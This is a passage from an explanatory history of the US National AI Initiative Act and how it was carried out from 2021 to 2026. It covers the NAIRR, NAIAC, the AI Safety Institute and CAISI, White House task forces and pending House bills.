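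Congress did not provide the $2.6 billion. Instead, NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits, which contributed computing time, data, software and training. Axios reported that the pilot would last two years. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the NAIRR in law, but it did not pass before that Congress ended.

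### The outside advisers

The Secretary of Commerce appointed NAIAC's first 27 members in April 2022, more than three months after the committee's first report was due. The report came out in May 2023. Among other things, the members asked the White House to fill its vacant AI posts, to fund the Initiative Office so it could carry out its mission, and to encourage wider use of NIST's framework.

The Initiative Office had its own director by October 2023, and federal agencies used the framework in their own AI policies, as NAIAC had recommended. It is hard to know how much credit the committee deserves, since many others wanted the same things. The White House did not adopt its proposal for one chief responsible AI officer for the whole government, although Biden later ordered individual agencies to appoint chief AI officers.

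The law enforcement subcommittee began work later and made its main recommendations in 2024. It called for federal agencies to disclose more of their policing tools in their public lists of AI uses, for law enforcement agencies to publish yearly summaries of their facial recognition use, and for better field tests of AI tools before police rely on them. At the end of 2024, federal law still did not require the facial recognition summaries.

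### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, gave agencies more than 100 tasks, according to the Government Accountability Office. The order used the Act's definition of AI and several of the Act's products. Biden gave NSF 90 days to launch the NAIRR pilot, and NSF met the deadline. He also told NIST to add to its risk framework a companion on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. NIST published the companion in July 2024.

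The order also went beyond the Act. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report safety test results for the most powerful new models. He created a White House AI Council under his deputy chief of staff for policy to coordinate the work. The National AI Initiative Office, the "central hub" of 2021, might have been expected to do this, but a deputy chief of staff has far more influence over cabinet departments than an office director within OSTP.

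The Commerce Department also set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST, at Biden's direction, to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. Some of its leaders had worked on the Initiative. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Latonero as head of international engagement and NIST's Elham Tabassi, who had co-chaired the interagency subcommittee on AI, as chief technology officer. No statute named the institute, so its future depended on the President and the Commerce Secretary. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

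### Criticisms of the early record

Much of the published criticism concerns related laws. In a December 2023 audit of the government's own use of AI, which other statutes and orders cover, the Government Accountability Office found incomplete lists of AI uses and overdue guidance from OMB, and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, 2023) examined 45 requirements in two executive orders and the AI in Government Act, and could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of them. It relied on public information, so agencies may have met some of the others without announcing it.

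The record under the National AI Initiative Act looks better than its delays suggest. The risk framework and the NAIRR plan were each only about a month late, and both were substantial pieces of work. NAIAC's delay is harder to excuse, since the Commerce Department had more than a year to appoint the members. The delay in the study of AI and jobs also mattered, because Congress had wanted it by January 2023, just as chatbots were coming into wide use, and had to wait almost two more years.

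It is fair to say that the Initiative Office had too few staff, and NAIAC made a similar complaint in 2023. But Congress had designed the office to borrow people from other agencies, and its small team did help produce the strategic plan and the NAIRR plan. Borrowed staff are easy to lose, though, and Parker, deBlanc-Knowles and Latonero had all moved on by the spring of 2024.

The office's lack of authority was a deeper problem that more staff would not have solved. Dean Ball, who worked at OSTP in 2025, told the newsletter Statecraft that even OSTP as a whole has "no formal power". The NAIRR pilot is the best evidence that coordination can still work, since agencies and companies contributed resources without a new appropriation. But the pilot started a year after the task force finished its plan, and only once the President had given NSF a deadline.

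## The Act under the second Trump administration, 2025–2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later, he ordered his staff to write an AI action plan and to revise Biden's rules on how agencies use and buy AI. A president can drop a predecessor's policies, but the Act is a statute, so its requirements for OSTP and the agencies remain in force until Congress changes them or they expire.

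As of July 2025, OSTP had nine government-wide duties on AI, according to the Government Accountability Office. Eight came from the Act. The ninth, from Trump's 2019 order, required the Select Committee to give technical advice to a workforce council that no longer existed.

### The Initiative Office

Karen Kornbluh was running the Initiative Office in November 2024, and it is unclear who runs it now. In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office described it as having a director and staff on loan from other agencies, but did not name anyone. Its description closely follows the Act's wording, so the auditors may have been restating what the law requires rather than reporting the office's actual staffing. OSTP gave the auditors written comments but declined to meet with them.

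OSTP's website does not settle the matter. In December 2026, its menu on the White House site listed the National Science and Technology Council and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, but not the Initiative Office. The ten newest headlines did not mention the office either. AI.gov, which the office used to run, now appears in a list of the President's key initiatives.

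This does not mean that Trump or OSTP abolished the office. The Act requires OSTP's director to have one but allows the director to "designate" an existing office, so a few OSTP staff could legally be doing the work under another title. Michael Kratsios, who predicted a long future for the office in 2021, makes that decision as OSTP's director. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025.

### NAIAC's advice and its empty calendar

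NAIAC voted on 28 January 2025 to approve a draft list of ten priorities for the new administration, as FedScoop reported. In the draft, NAIAC asked Trump to "fully staff and resource" the Initiative Office, much as it had asked Biden in 2023. It also wanted more money for NIST and the AI Safety Institute. Its other proposals included:

- a national campaign to teach the public the basics of AI;
- a version of NIST's risk framework for schools;
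- a strategy for workers whom AI displaces;
- a health care subcommittee under the Select Committee;
- a shared system for testing AI models, based on the one that agencies use to approve cloud services;
- a White House task force on AI threats to people's digital safety.

NAIAC also recommended that a cross-agency body set priorities for AI research funding. The Act already requires something similar, since the Interagency Committee must propose a coordinated budget.

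The members tried to make the advice welcome by tying it to Trump's first-term orders in the footnotes. They also credited him with signing the Act on 20 December 2019, although Congress passed it over his veto more than a year later.

It is unclear whether NAIAC still has members. Members usually serve three years, so the terms of the first 27 would have ended around April 2025 unless the Secretary of Commerce extended them. That month, NIST invited nominations for NAIAC and several other committees in a Federal Register (2025) notice. In July, NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* showed no scheduled meetings.

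NIST invited nominations again after the AI Action Plan came out, and told applicants that members might also have to advise on the plan's topics. None of these notices lists a current member or a meeting after January 2025. The repeated calls suggest that the Commerce Department meant to keep the committee going, at least formally. The committee's charter lasts until September 2028.

### Where coordination moved

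OSTP led the writing of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025 after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. According to *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, the plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. The plan covers much more than the Act does, including permits for data centres and export controls on chips.

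Part of the plan sets research priorities for several agencies, which is the Interagency Committee's job. These priorities include understanding how AI systems reach their outputs, keeping the systems under human control and protecting them from attack. But the plan does not replace the strategic plan that the Act requires, and it recommends that OSTP publish a new one.

Kratsios defended the plan before the House Science Committee's research panel in January 2026. Government Executive (2026) reported that several Democrats doubted agencies could carry it out after the mass dismissals of 2025, and that some members worried the President's budget request was too small. The Initiative Office faced a similar problem because it borrows staff from these agencies.

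The Action Plan names the Chief AI Officers Council as the main venue for coordinating agencies' adoption of AI. OMB created the council in 2024 under Biden's order, and its future became uncertain when Trump revoked that order. An OMB memo of April 2025 called for a council within 90 days, to last five years unless OMB extends it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. When the plan was released, MeriTalk could find no sign that the council had met again, and OMB did not answer the outlet's questions.

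In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) identified nine council members by June 2026, compared with 17 under Biden. They found that 89% of Trump's members came from government jobs, against 19% of Biden's, and concluded that the council had moved from governing AI to deploying it. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because Denford and colleagues classified Biden's members by the job they held before joining, but Trump's by their current job. Since agencies choose their own officials for the council, this difference could account for much of the gap. The change in OMB's written instructions is better evidence for their conclusion.

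Most of the council's work lies outside the Act, but it overlaps with one of the Initiative Office's duties, which is to promote access to new AI tools and expertise across the government. The council is better placed than the office to do this because OMB runs it and can issue instructions to agencies.

The Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to use AI in scientific research, is closer to what Congress had in mind in 2020. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission, over four times what the Act had authorized for the department across five years. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since an announcement can combine several sources of funds. The mission overlaps with the department's duties under the Act to support AI for simulations and scientific data, and with the Interagency Committee's task of coordinating research. It does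 not carry out the committee's legal duties, such as producing the strategic plan and the yearly report to Congress.

### Senior advisers and the Super Intelligence Force

A few people close to the President held much of the influence over AI policy. David Sacks, an investor, became the White House's "AI and crypto czar", a post with no basis in the Act. The czar also co-chaired PCAST, a council of up to 24 outside and government experts, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser, worked on the administration's proposals for a national AI framework. These advisers could shape policy in ways the Initiative Office never could, but their work depended on who held the jobs. Krishnan announced in June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month, according to Reuters' *White House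 AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026), and by October Sacks was no longer czar.

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The name follows a September executive order that required agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order cannot change the wording of the Act, so the Initiative Office keeps its legal name. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the Vice President, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and Sacks among its members.

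Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) described two early projects in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is building a system through which AI companies can warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a group on the accord that AI executives signed in September with Trump, who calls it "morally binding". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

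The Act makes the Initiative Office the point of contact for companies on federal AI work, so its role overlaps somewhat with that of the new task force. But the Act does not assign incident reporting to the office or to the Interagency Committee. Congress also kept the Initiative out of intelligence work, whereas the country's top intelligence official leads the task force.

The overlap with NAIAC is clearer. The task force commissioned the President's science advisers, presumably PCAST, to write a report on AI risks that will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". NAIAC's duties include advising the President on the state of the science and on safety, security and accountability, so it was an obvious choice to write the report if it had enough members.

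### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, which described it as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025).

CAISI kept much of the institute's work despite its new name. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with companies and to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to evaluate foreign systems and defend American interests in international standards bodies. The Action Plan gave CAISI the lead in assessing national security risks from the most advanced models. The Act's section on NIST makes this kind of testing optional, so CAISI still depends on the Commerce Secretary's support.

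In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, then chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

### The Act's continuing mandates

The Interagency Committee must update the strategic plan every three years, and the latest update was due by 23 May 2026. NSF asked for public comments in April 2025, and in January 2026 the House Science Committee was still saying that the administration intended to produce a new plan. The finished plan is not among the ten newest items on OSTP's website, which go back to May 2026. Unless it was published elsewhere or earlier in 2026, the Interagency Committee has missed its deadline.

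OSTP has continued to set research priorities in other ways. The White House's *Science* page lists memoranda on research priorities for fiscal years 2027 and 2028, but these cover all of federal science and do not replace a plan with goals and metrics for AI.

The Action Plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST can legally do much of this, since the Act does not require the framework to mention any of those subjects by name. The Act does require NIST to define fairness, bias and ethics as aspects of trustworthy AI. NIST could rewrite those definitions, but it could not delete them unless Congress changed the Act.

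The NAIRR has done better than most of the Act's projects. The Action Plan called for a lasting version of the pilot, and NSF then announced a NAIRR Operations Center. This follows the task force's 2023 advice that a separate organisation handle daily operations. NSF also agreed to put $75 million, and the chip company NVIDIA $77 million, into open AI models for science, a project led by the Allen Institute for AI. These additions are useful but fall far short of the $2.6 billion system in the task force's plan, and no law yet requires NSF to keep the NAIRR running.

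The Act's funding authorizations ended on 30 September 2025, so supporters of AI research at NSF can no longer cite an amount in the Act to question a lower request from the President.

### New bills built on the Act

In January 2026 the House Science Committee announced that it would consider legislation to reauthorize the Act. *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Kratsios urged Congress at the committee's hearing to pass a federal AI standard to replace a patchwork of state rules.

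On 25 June the House Science Committee approved ten narrower bills instead of a single reauthorization. Most would give NIST or NSF new tasks, such as tracking flaws in AI systems, documenting models and teaching AI in schools. The committee's published summaries of the bills do not mention the Initiative Office, the Interagency Committee or NAIAC. Members seem more interested in the Act's research and standards work than in repairing its coordinating bodies.

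The committee voted 29–0 to approve the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385), which would establish the NAIRR in law. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that advanced research might otherwise happen only inside large companies that can afford the computing. An earlier version stalled after committee approval in 2024, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence that this one will pass.

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), also Obernolte's, would give CAISI a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It passed by the same margin. Members added work on standards for AI agents, research on how to explain models' behavior, and assessments of how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own.

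Committee members could not agree on funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress had provided for 2026. Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, more than the Act authorized for all of NIST's AI work for 2025. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, favoured an increase but did not want the issue to delay the bill, and Obernolte withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts CAISI can hire.

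The case for $100 million is fairly strong if Congress expects CAISI to do everything in the bill. Testing advanced models requires scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and a centre with many duties and a small budget would repeat NIST's experience under the Act. Still, Obernolte admitted that nobody yet knew the right figure.

Two other proposals would each add CAISI to the Act in a new section 5304. In April, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the first, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would authorize $10 million for 2027 and end CAISI's mandate after six years. NIST's director would run the centre. The centre could not force companies to share data, and no government agency could use what they shared to regulate them.

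The second, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish CAISI and another three months to appoint its director. The centre would evaluate American and foreign systems, compare American and foreign progress, and develop voluntary security standards.

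Other parts of the draft go much further than the Act. They set transparency rules for companies that have over $50 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They also provide for licensed outside organisations to audit these companies. CAISI would analyse the audit reports, which would make an office within the Act part of a regulatory system. The draft would also override many state AI laws.

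The draft also uses two definitions of AI. It keeps the Act's definition for the section on CAISI, but its rules for companies use a broader one that closely resembles the 2019 defense act's. The same software could count as AI in one part of the law and not in another. This may matter little for the largest models, which would meet both definitions, but Congress could easily avoid the confusion by using the Act's definition throughout.

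Committee approval allows House leaders to schedule a vote on H.R. 2385 and H.R. 9363 but does not require them to. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses.
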